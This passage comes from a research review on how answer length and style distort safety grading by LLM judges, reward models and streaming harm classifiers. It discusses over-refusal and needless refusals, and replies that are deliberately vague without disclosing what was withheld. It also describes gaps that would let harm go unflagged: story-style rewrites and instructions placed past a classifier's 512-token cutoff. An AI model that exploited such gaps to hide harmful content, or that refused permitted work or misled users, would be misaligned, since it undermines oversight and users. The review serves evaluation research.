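As a remedy, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant propose a jury, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. They tried one jury of the larger models from each family, one of the smaller models, and one of three judges picked for agreement with people, robustness and opposite biases. The third jury (Command R+, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) did best in both tests. Its agreement with people was 70%, about the same as its best members'.

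A majority vote removes a bias only if most jurors don't share it. On longer wording, the three jurors' scores were 0, −5 and +8, which roughly cancel. On the apology, they were −2, +46 and +66, so two jurors often voted for the apologetic answer and outvoted the third. Nine of the 11 judges strongly favoured the apology, so few others were available to balance them. The jury remained sensitive to apologies and to the order of the answers. The researchers chose the jurors using results from the same data they tested the jury on, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

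*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a related problem with four judges that label a single answer as harmful or safe. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. The study collected 6,642 human ratings of answers by four open models, and most of the answers were obtained with jailbreaks. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

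That figure applies only to hard cases. To save effort, the researchers had people rate only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to recognise. The researchers did not measure whether length affected the errors. But when a judge can hardly tell harmful from harmless answers by their content, features such as tone and length can more easily affect its ratings.

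Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest, but did not test, asking graders specific questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of asking which answer is safer.

### Clinicians asked which answer is better

In the clinical study by Elhassan and colleagues, the winning answers were longer. The researchers tested how well different groups of features predicted the votes, using the 5,168 comparisons in which both answers had full ratings.

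They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 − ℓ/ℓ₀, where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the votes under the fitted model and ℓ₀ is the log-likelihood under a model without features, equivalent to a coin flip here. The measure is 0 for a model no better than a coin flip and approaches 1 for a model that predicts every vote with certainty. The last column of the table converts it into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the answer the clinician chose.

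| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, and ratings of clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Signs of refusal or escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that they outweigh safety. The figure for the surface features, 0.588, is only slightly higher than the 0.551 for the safety ratings, and the two groups overlap a great deal. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the figure by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.143. The remaining 0.41 or so could be credited to either group, because answers that clinicians rated accurate and harmless also tended to get good ratings for clarity and completeness.

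"Surface" is also a misleading name for completeness, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign or a drug interaction may be dangerous. The clinicians who voted also gave the ratings, so someone who liked an answer may have rated it clearer. The study gives no figure for length alone, so length could account for most of the 0.588 or very little of it.

Refusals barely affected the votes, but they made up only about 5% of answers or less in every breakdown. The study therefore provides little evidence on how clinicians choose between a short refusal and a long reply.

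Elhassan and colleagues also split the answers into short and long ones. By the ratings, 22.6% of short answers and 49.7% of long ones failed on harmlessness. But long answers often belong to long, complicated cases, where failures were also more common. Clinicians tended to prefer the longer of two answers to the same case, and a difference between cases does not show that the longer answer in a pair is less safe. Both percentages exceed the harmlessness failure rate of every model in the study's main table, where the highest is 18.0%, so the researchers must have calculated them on some other basis.

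### Why the two studies disagree

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant changed the length of an answer and asked language models which version was safer. Elhassan and colleagues asked clinicians which answer was better, without altering the answers. Only the clinicians seemed to favour longer answers, which could be due to the question, the kind of grader or the way length varied.

The experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, described in the first section, helps narrow this down because it used language models and rewritten answers but its question was about general quality.

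| Study | Grader | Question | How length varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | Language models | Which is safer? | Rewording | Little effect on win rates, some preference for shorter versions |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Language models | Which is better? | Rewording | Verdict reversed in about 35% of pairs |
| Elhassan and colleagues | Clinicians | Which is better? | As the models wrote them | Longer answers won more often |

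The first two rows differ mainly in what the judges were asked, which suggests that judges reward longer wording when asked about quality and mostly ignore it when asked about safety. That would make sense, since detail can make an answer more helpful but doesn't obviously make it safer. The comparison is rough because Tripathi and colleagues reworded only the losing answers and counted every reversal, while Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reworded all the answers and reported only the net change. The hint in the safety judges' instructions could also explain some of the difference.

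Unlike a rewording, which adds little but words, a longer answer from a different model usually adds content, such as another possible diagnosis or the reason for a test. The clinicians may have been voting for that content, so their votes don't establish a length bias.

A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give clinicians and language models the same medical answers, each paired with a longer rewording that a separate group had checked for changes in meaning. They would ask half of the clinicians and half of the models which version was better, and the rest which was safer. They would report refusals separately, because a longer refusal and a longer set of harmful instructions may well get opposite verdicts.

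### Style and the labelling of single answers

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how style affects classifiers that label a single answer as harmful or safe. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels and agreed with them in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had left the harm in place, at least in people's judgement. The table shows how often four classifiers called a harmful answer safe (missed harm) or a safe answer harmful (false alarms).

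| Classifier | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, list | Missed harm, news | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier changed the most on stories. Its miss rate rose 24 points, from 6 of the 50 harmful answers to 18. WildGuard's rose 10 points, which is only five answers. Three of the classifiers missed more harm in stories and also raised fewer false alarms, so the story form made them more likely to call any answer safe. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly in the opposite direction.

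These are effects of style. A story is probably longer than the answer it retells, but a news report often is too, and Eiras and colleagues did not compare stories of different lengths. Their results show that a classifier can be accurate on one model's answers and much less accurate on the same content in another style. If preference training changes a model's style as well as the length of its answers, the measured rate of harm could change even if the actual harm does not.

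Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, found that LLM judges overrated the harm of answers that agreed to a harmful request but contained nothing useful, even when instructed to count such answers as harmless. This effect of wording is almost the reverse of the apology effect, in which an apology can make a harmful answer look safe. Older measures that compare an answer's words with those of a reference answer ranked harmful answers above harmless ones more reliably than the LLM judges did.

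### More tokens, more chances of a false alarm

Some classifiers check an answer while the model is still writing it, so that a developer can stop the model partway through. Length directly affects these streaming detectors, because each new token gives them another chance to flag the answer.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a detector that estimates a small risk q at every token and combines the estimates:

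R_t = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_t)

R_t is the total risk after t tokens. It can never fall, and the detector raises an alarm when it passes a threshold, here 50%. Suppose the detector gives every token of a harmless answer a risk of 0.0005. The total would be 9.5% after 200 tokens and 63% after 2,000. The alarm would go off at token 1,386 purely because of the answer's length.

The study compares this detector with an earlier one, Kelp, which uses the highest score of any token so far. Kelp doesn't add up small risks, but its false alarms also become more likely as answers get longer. If each token has an independent one-in-2,000 chance of a mistaken high score, the chance of a false alarm is again 9.5% after 200 tokens and 63% after 2,000. Training partly counteracts this by penalising the detector for a high final risk on long safe answers.

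Garg and colleagues sorted safe answers by length into five equal groups and counted the false alarms in each. The answers came from three models, given prompts from two safety datasets, S-Eval and WildGuard. On S-Eval, most of both detectors' false alarms were in the longest fifth, but on WildGuard the pattern varied between models.

An overall error rate can hide this concentration. The researchers set each detector's threshold to allow at most 5% false alarms on validation data. If the false-alarm rate on the test data were also 5%, and more than half of the false alarms were in the longest fifth, that fifth would have a rate above 12.5%, and the other four fifths would have a combined rate of about 3% or less.

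Length may not be the cause, or the only cause, because the researchers did not lengthen any answers. Short safe answers are often refusals, which are easy to recognise, while long ones may discuss a dangerous subject responsibly. Consistent with this, when the models re-answered the S-Eval prompts whose original answers were safe, between 50% and 85% of the new answers contained a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% to 31% for WildGuard. The figure was 85% for the Llama model on S-Eval, so the longest fifth of its safe answers may include most of those that are not refusals, and the detectors could be reacting to their subject matter. Researchers could test this by padding the same safe answers to several lengths and counting the false alarms again.

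Either way, a detector of this kind interrupts long, careful answers on sensitive subjects more often than short refusals. A developer who measured harm by its alarms would conclude that a model had become safer when it had only started to refuse more often.

### Classifiers that read only the beginning

Other classifiers have the opposite problem, because they receive only the start of a long answer. To test whether their method reduced harmful output, Garg and colleagues let models write up to 2,048 tokens but gave the HarmBench classifier only the first 512, so the last three-quarters of the longest answers were not graded.

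*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026), a study of whether faster ways of running models weaken their refusals, used the same limit for HarmBench and 1,024 tokens for Llama Guard 3. The cutoff could hardly have affected its results, since eight of the nine models wrote at most 512 tokens. Neither study measured the cutoff's effect.

A limit on how many tokens a safety classifier reads can distort a comparison between a model with a length correction and one without. Suppose the uncorrected model writes 600 tokens of background on a poison and then 100 tokens of instructions for making it. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens labels this answer safe because the instructions come after the cutoff. The corrected model writes 200 tokens of background and the same instructions, and the classifier labels this answer harmful. The correction seems to have made the model more dangerous,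 even though both answers contain the same instructions.

Such cases may be uncommon. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports how well classifiers separate harmful from safe answers across all thresholds. When given only the first 30% of an answer, they reached about 85% to 95% of their score on full answers. Some of that score comes from the request, which the classifiers were also given. The figures are averages, so they do not measure how often the classifiers miss harm that comes late in an answer. For a 2,048-token answer, 512 tokens is only 25%, less than the 30% these classifiers were given.

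Detectors can also miss very short harmful answers, such as a wrong "Yes" to someone who asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a streaming detector for several languages, points out that some detection rules cannot catch such an answer. For example, a rule that requires ten high-scoring tokens in a row will never flag a three-token answer. Developers use such rules because a single high score in a long answer is often a mistake.

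The usual test scores don't reveal when a detector misses very short harmful answers, because few test sets contain many of them. If they make up 1% of the harmful answers and the detector misses them all, its detection rate falls by only one percentage point. *HaloGuard 2.0* therefore accepts only rules that can raise an alarm on an answer of one to three tokens. Its rule for English lets one token trigger the alarm if that token's score is high enough. This also gives long safe answers more chances of a false alarm, so the required score has to be very high.

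## Whether length-controlled grading corrects verdicts on safety

Length-controlled grading adjusts a judge's verdicts after they are given, to estimate what they would have been if both answers had been equally long. On general instructions, it has brought rankings of models closer to people's votes. It is much less suited to safety. Leaving out what the user asked for makes a refusal both short and safe, so removing the effect of length can also remove part of what the grader was supposed to judge.

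### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

The best-known version belongs to AlpacaEval, the benchmark of 805 general instructions. In its 2024 form, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a baseline answer to each instruction and also acted as the judge, giving the probability that the tested model's answer was better. The ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a formula with three terms to the judge's verdicts. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, it is

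P(m beats b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The first term is the general difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the second term, Δ is how many characters longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh flattens out, this term is 0.76φ for an answer that is one standard deviation longer and only 0.96φ for an answer that is two standard deviations longer. The third term adjusts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

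The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit the formula to all the models on the leaderboard together, to estimate the difficulty γ_x of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties and fit the remaining terms for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others.
3. Set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for each instruction and take the average.

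Suppose that for one instruction the three terms are 0.2, 0.8 (the length term) and −0.5. They add up to 0.5, which gives the model a 62% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers the sum to −0.3 and the chance to 43%. The result still has the properties of a win rate, since the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 43% into 57%.

### Results on general instructions

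Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. A good measure of a model's ability shouldn't change much with such an instruction.

| Model | Ordinary win rate: verbose, standard, concise | Length-controlled win rate: verbose, standard, concise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3%, 50.0%, 22.9% | 51.6%, 50.0%, 41.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6%, 18.3%, 13.7% | 23.2%, 23.7%, 23.0% |
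| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2%, 15.8%, 9.4% | 33.8%, 30.2%, 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4%, 15.7%, 9.2% | 30.3%, 25.3%, 18.2% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between concise and verbose answers shrank from 41 points to 10. For Claude 2.1 it shrank only from 15 points to 12, although the ratio of the verbose score to the concise score fell from 2.7 to 1.7. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because a model told to be concise also leaves things out.

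The correction also raised the rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Models with short answers rose the most in the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while a preference-trained Mistral model that averaged 2,616 characters fell eight.

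These results are from early 2024, on models that developers have since replaced. They also treat people's votes as the standard, though Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that voters may respond to surface features too. Closer agreement with Chatbot Arena is therefore evidence that the corrected judge ranks models more as people do, on the kind of prompts people give a chatbot.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

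Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction for its human votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the announcement by the group that then ran the site, calls it style control. The ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, and style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + w · (f_A − f_B) )

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, f_A and f_B list the length and markdown formatting (headers, lists and bold text) of their answers, and w is a set of weights estimated from the votes. The ranking uses only the strengths. The announcement opens with two puzzling results, GPT-4o mini's high rank and Claude's low rank, and reports that the ranking changed when length and markdown were held fixed.

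The method is still in use and has spread. The site, now called Arena, still hosts the explanation, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang. A later LMArena post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds an answer's emoji count and emotional tone to the list of features. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, has a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

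Arena describes its analysis as observational and warns that tone may be correlated with quality in ways the regression can't account for. The same is true of length, and the problem is especially bad when one of the answers is a refusal.

### A length term that absorbs refusals

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts at the same length as the baseline and wins half of those comparisons. It refuses the other 20 in one line, while the baseline writes a full reply. The refusals are then 2.5 standard deviations shorter than the baseline's replies. The table shows what the AlpacaEval formula would give without its prompt term.

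| The 20 refusals | Judge prefers the refusal | Ordinary win rate | φ | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All needless, and the judge marks them down | 5% | 41% | +3.0 | 50% |
| All justified, and the judge rewards them | 95% | 59% | −3.0 | 50% |
| Ten of each | 95% and 5% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, the correction hides a model's needless refusals. In the second, it removes the credit for refusing harmful requests. Both happen because the only short answers are the refusals, so the length term can account for the judge's entire preference for or against them. The third row neither needs nor gets a correction, but only because the two kinds of refusal happen to balance.

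Dubois and colleagues tested a case close to the first row by attacking their own benchmark. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This nearly useless set of answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%, because the formula attributed the losses to length. To prevent this, the published version mildly penalizes large values of φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model's weakness before length. The penalty lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

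The length-balanced win rate, a simpler correction, did much worse on this test. It splits the comparisons into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then weights the two groups equally. It raised the score of the truncated answers by 40.8 points. A model that refused 95% of prompts in one line and wrote long, excellent answers to the rest would get half of its score from those few answers.

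AlpacaEval contains mostly ordinary instructions, so refusals do little damage there. The same formula would do damage on a set of prompts where refusing is often the right decision.

### Estimating verdicts on answers that nobody wrote

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model's answers would be preferred if both answers in each pair were the same length. For ordinary answers, the adjustment is modest because the data include many pairs of similar length. A one-line refusal and a page of instructions always differ greatly in length, so the estimate for such pairs depends on the assumed shape of the length term.

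Suppose most ordinary answers in a dataset differ in length from their rivals by less than half a standard deviation, and φ is 1. Over that range, the tanh curve and a straight line predict win rates within a percentage point of each other, so the ordinary answers aren't enough to tell which is right. But for refusals that are 2.5 standard deviations shorter than their rivals and win 10% of the time, the corrected win rate is 23% with the tanh curve and 58% with the straight line. The choice of curve therefore determines whether the judge appears to favour the refusals or their rivals.

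Matching answers by length, as AdapAlpaca does, avoids the extrapolation but would leave few pairs to compare, since hardly any full reply is as short as a refusal. If every refusal were short and every other answer long, a regression could not separate the effect of length from the effect of refusal, even with more data of the same kind.

### Length as a consequence of withholding content

The way the correction treats length is a deeper difficulty than missing data. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted *mediator*, a step through which one thing affects another. The model affects the length of the answer, and the length affects the verdict. The correction blocks this path and leaves any direct effect of quality in place, which makes sense if a model is merely wordy.

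When a model refuses, it withholds the instructions, which makes the answer both shorter and safer. Controlling for length therefore removes some of the effect that withholding the instructions has on the grade.

Controlling for length can erase a correct safety verdict even when the grader has no length bias. Suppose a grader scores replies to harmful requests by deducting one point for every 100 words of usable instructions. A refusal scores 0, and a reply with 400 words of instructions scores −4. If the replies contain nothing else, a regression on length shows a drop of exactly one point per 100 words. Setting the difference in length to zero then raises the harmful reply's score from −4 to 0, the same as the refusal's.

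It is also unclear what the corrected figure would measure. A reply that withheld the instructions but was as long as one that gave them could be a padded refusal, a better-explained refusal or a partial answer. A judge could reasonably give each a different verdict, but a formula that uses only character count would predict the same verdict for all three.

Length bias may still affect safety verdicts, since a judge may well mark down a refusal partly for being short. Correcting this requires comparing refusals with other refusals, or at least giving refusal its own term in the statistical model.

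### How voters and judges treat refusals

Two studies by Stefan Pasch do the latter. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, each comparing two answers to a single prompt. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. Both judges had to choose the better answer or call a tie, and were not asked which was safer.

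Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest, with 88% accuracy. A refusal counts as ethical if the model declines because the request may be harmful, illegal or inappropriate, and as technical if the model can't do the task, for example because it has no access to current news. Answers that raise a concern but still help count as disclaimers. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers and technical ones 3.2%.

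The second study then used linear regression to predict whether an answer won from the kind of answer, its length, its similarity in meaning to the prompt, and the same features of the rival answer. The last three columns of the table give the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, with the other features held fixed.

| Grader | Win rate, ordinary answers | Win rate, ethical refusals | Effect of ethical refusal | Effect of technical refusal | Effect of one standard deviation more length |
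|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 36% | 8% | −32 | −20 | +11 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 31% | −12 | −20 | +6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 27% | −23 | −29 | +14 |

Ethical refusals still lost 32 points with users when length was held fixed. The gap without this control was slightly smaller, at 28 points, probably because a prompt that makes one model refuse often makes the other refuse too, and a refusal does better against another refusal. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the votes against ordinary answers.

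Users and GPT-4o also differ widely when length is held fixed. Users penalised ethical refusals 20 points more than GPT-4o did, but the two agreed on technical refusals. Length can't easily explain this, since technical refusals tend to be short too. Pasch suggests that LLM judges reward ethical refusals because their training favoured such behaviour. Pasch did not test this explanation, but it would fit the experiment in the previous section, where an apology made most judges rate an answer as safer.

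### How much of the penalty is due to length

If a typical refusal is one standard deviation shorter than the average answer, the regression implies that it loses 32.2 points with users for refusing and 10.8 for being short. Length therefore accounts for 25% of the total 43.0-point penalty. The same calculation gives 34% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3 70B.

If a refusal is only half a standard deviation shorter, the shares drop to 14%, 20% and 23%. A full standard deviation is probably near the upper limit, because answer lengths usually vary so much that even an empty answer isn't far below average. In the helpful-and-harmless data, for example, an empty reply would be about 1.1 standard deviations shorter than the average chosen one. Counting a tie as half a win hardly changes the results, giving shares of 25%, 35% and 40% for a full standard deviation.

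But the figure for users cannot be taken literally. The regression starts from the 36% win rate of ordinary answers and predicts about 4% for an ethical refusal of average length and −7% for one that is a standard deviation shorter. A win rate can't be negative, so being shorter cannot lower a refusal's win rate by the full 11 points. That estimate comes almost entirely from ordinary answers, which greatly outnumber refusals, and there is no reason length should matter equally for both. Once a user has seen that one chatbot declined and the other did the job, the refusal's length may hardly matter.

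For GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the predictions stay above zero and the shares are more believable. But the shares still depend on the assumption that extra length helps a refusal as much as it helps a recipe.

In Pasch's first study, voters judged refusals less harshly when they were detailed and addressed the specific request than when they used stock phrases. Voters were also less harsh when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as a request involving illegal content. A longer refusal often contains a reason or a suggestion, so voters may have been rewarding those rather than the extra words. If so, a length correction would unfairly lower the scores of better refusals.

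A better correction would estimate a separate effect of length for each kind of answer, using refusals of different lengths to the same prompts. It would adjust for length when comparing two refusals or two full answers, but not when comparing a refusal with a full answer. It would also need independent labels for which prompts deserved a refusal. Pasch did not judge which refusals were right, so the 32-point penalty reflects both users who were annoyed by a needless refusal and users who wanted something harmful.

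Even a perfect correction for length would still measure what graders prefer. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer (2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, and that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. Length is one element of style, and adjusting for it can't add a judgement of safety that the verdicts didn't contain.

### A length correction for reward models

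Reward models offer a more direct test, because benchmarks contain safety pairs with a known right answer. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected finished reward models without retraining them. (They are not the group behind the attention-weighted loss.) They assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length, and they estimate the bonus in three steps:

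1. Record the length and reward of every answer in a large set.
2. At each length, fit a straight line to the answers of similar length, with the nearest ones counting most. Repeat the fit with less weight on outliers.
3. Subtract the fitted value from each answer's reward.

The evaluation covered 33 reward models on RewardBench, whose four parts test ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The best version of the length correction, which also subtracts a fixed penalty per character, raised the average score by 3.11 points. Almost every reward model improved, and the largest drop was about one point.

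The gain in the four-part average could have come entirely from a rise of 12.4 points on difficult chat, with no change on safety. Length corrections are unusually likely to help on difficult chat, where a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 90%, compared with 60% on the whole benchmark. Huang and colleagues found that some overcorrection improved results on this benchmark. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bonus, which is more than enough to remove the correlation between reward and length.

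The method also assumes that true quality is unrelated to length across the set of prompts. Huang and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for a subset, such as prompts that ask for concise answers. Safety prompts are another such subset, because the better answer is usually short when a request is harmful and long when it only sounds dangerous.

Suppose a reward model gives a one-line refusal 1.0 and a full reply 1.5, whether the request is harmful or harmless. The estimated length bonus is 0.3 for the refusal and 1.1 for the reply, so the corrected scores are 0.7 and 0.4. The refusal now scores higher in both cases, which corrects the verdict on the harmful request but makes the verdict on the harmless one wrong. If the test has equally many of each, the safety score stays the same.

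Huang and colleagues also trained policies by DPO on preference pairs labelled with the corrected rewards. With one reward model, correcting the rewards raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 41.0% to 50.5% and cut the average answer from 2,438 characters to 1,858. This is a good result for general instructions, but the other tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following, not refusals.

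### Safety scores that fell

Two corrections that target surface features in general, including length, have separate safety scores. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind SamPO, propose one of them, CARP, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. CARP rests on the idea that the question can be inferred from a good answer but not from padding or flattery.

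CARP first trains a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. The reconstruction error is low if the answer sticks closely to the prompt. CARP then adds the difference in error between the chosen and rejected answers to the margin when training the reward model. As a result, the reward model gives lower rewards to answers with high errors.

They compared CARP with a plain reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs meant to break the link between surface features and the verdict. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

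| Reward model | Safety, 2B | All parts, 2B | Safety, 9B | All parts, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.2% | 72.5% | 89.7% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 68.9% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 79.1% | 74.5% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Both corrections raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on safety at both model sizes. With RRM, safety accuracy fell by 14 and 9 points. With CARP and the larger model, it fell by only 1.5 points. The safety scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 740, so that drop is a difference of 11 pairs and could be due to chance.

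Lu and colleagues had expected trouble with safety, because a refusal departs from what the user asked for and so looks off-topic by CARP's measure, while a harmful reply looks relevant. They therefore switched off the extra term for the training pairs, about 7% of the total, where the chosen answer's error was much higher than the rejected one's. They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem.

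These losses need not come from correcting length. CARP's error measure was almost uncorrelated with length, and the explanation about relevance would hold even if refusals were long. But another result suggests that length could have contributed. Lu and colleagues used the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues to compare the rewards for longer and shorter versions of helpful answers. The plain 9B model favoured short answers, preferring the longer version only 24.6% of the time, while CARP preferred it 48.0% of the time and so had almost no preference. Favouring short answers may have helped the plain model on harmful requests, where the right answer is often the shorter one. This is a guess, because Lu and colleagues ran the length test only on helpful answers.

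A clean test would correct only for length, as Huang and colleagues do, and report accuracy separately for safety pairs where the model should refuse and pairs where it should comply.

### Partial answers

In both kinds of safety pair, the right answer is either a refusal or full compliance. A partial answer falls between the two in length and content, and Zheng and colleagues found that people and reward models disagree about such answers.

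In one study, 480 people rated replies to questionable requests. Each person played a user with a harmless motive in some exchanges and a malicious one in others. People liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Among the other replies, they preferred partial compliance, meaning a vague or general answer. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

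The researchers then scored the same five kinds of reply with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. They presented each request in three ways: alone, with a harmless motive, and with a malicious motive. Whatever the motive, the graders often ranked partial compliance last among the alternatives to full compliance. Several reward models scored the flat refusal highest when the motive was malicious. The graders' rankings also differed. On 440 requests that looked harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive.

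A preference for long answers can't explain why partial compliance scored so badly, because a general explanation is normally longer than "I can't answer that." If a reward model favours long answers, correcting for length would lower the partial answer's score more than the flat refusal's and move the ranking further from what people preferred. If it favours short answers, as several newer reward models do, the correction would raise the partial answer's score, but only by as much as its length had lowered it.

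Users ranked compliance with malicious requests highest, so their ranking isn't a standard of safety. The reward models may have been right to mark down partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues defined as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that anything was withheld. A grader might penalize such a reply for dishonesty and prefer one that gave the same general information and openly declined the rest. To find out, researchers would have to score both versions at equal length and have people check separately whether each was safe, useful and candid.
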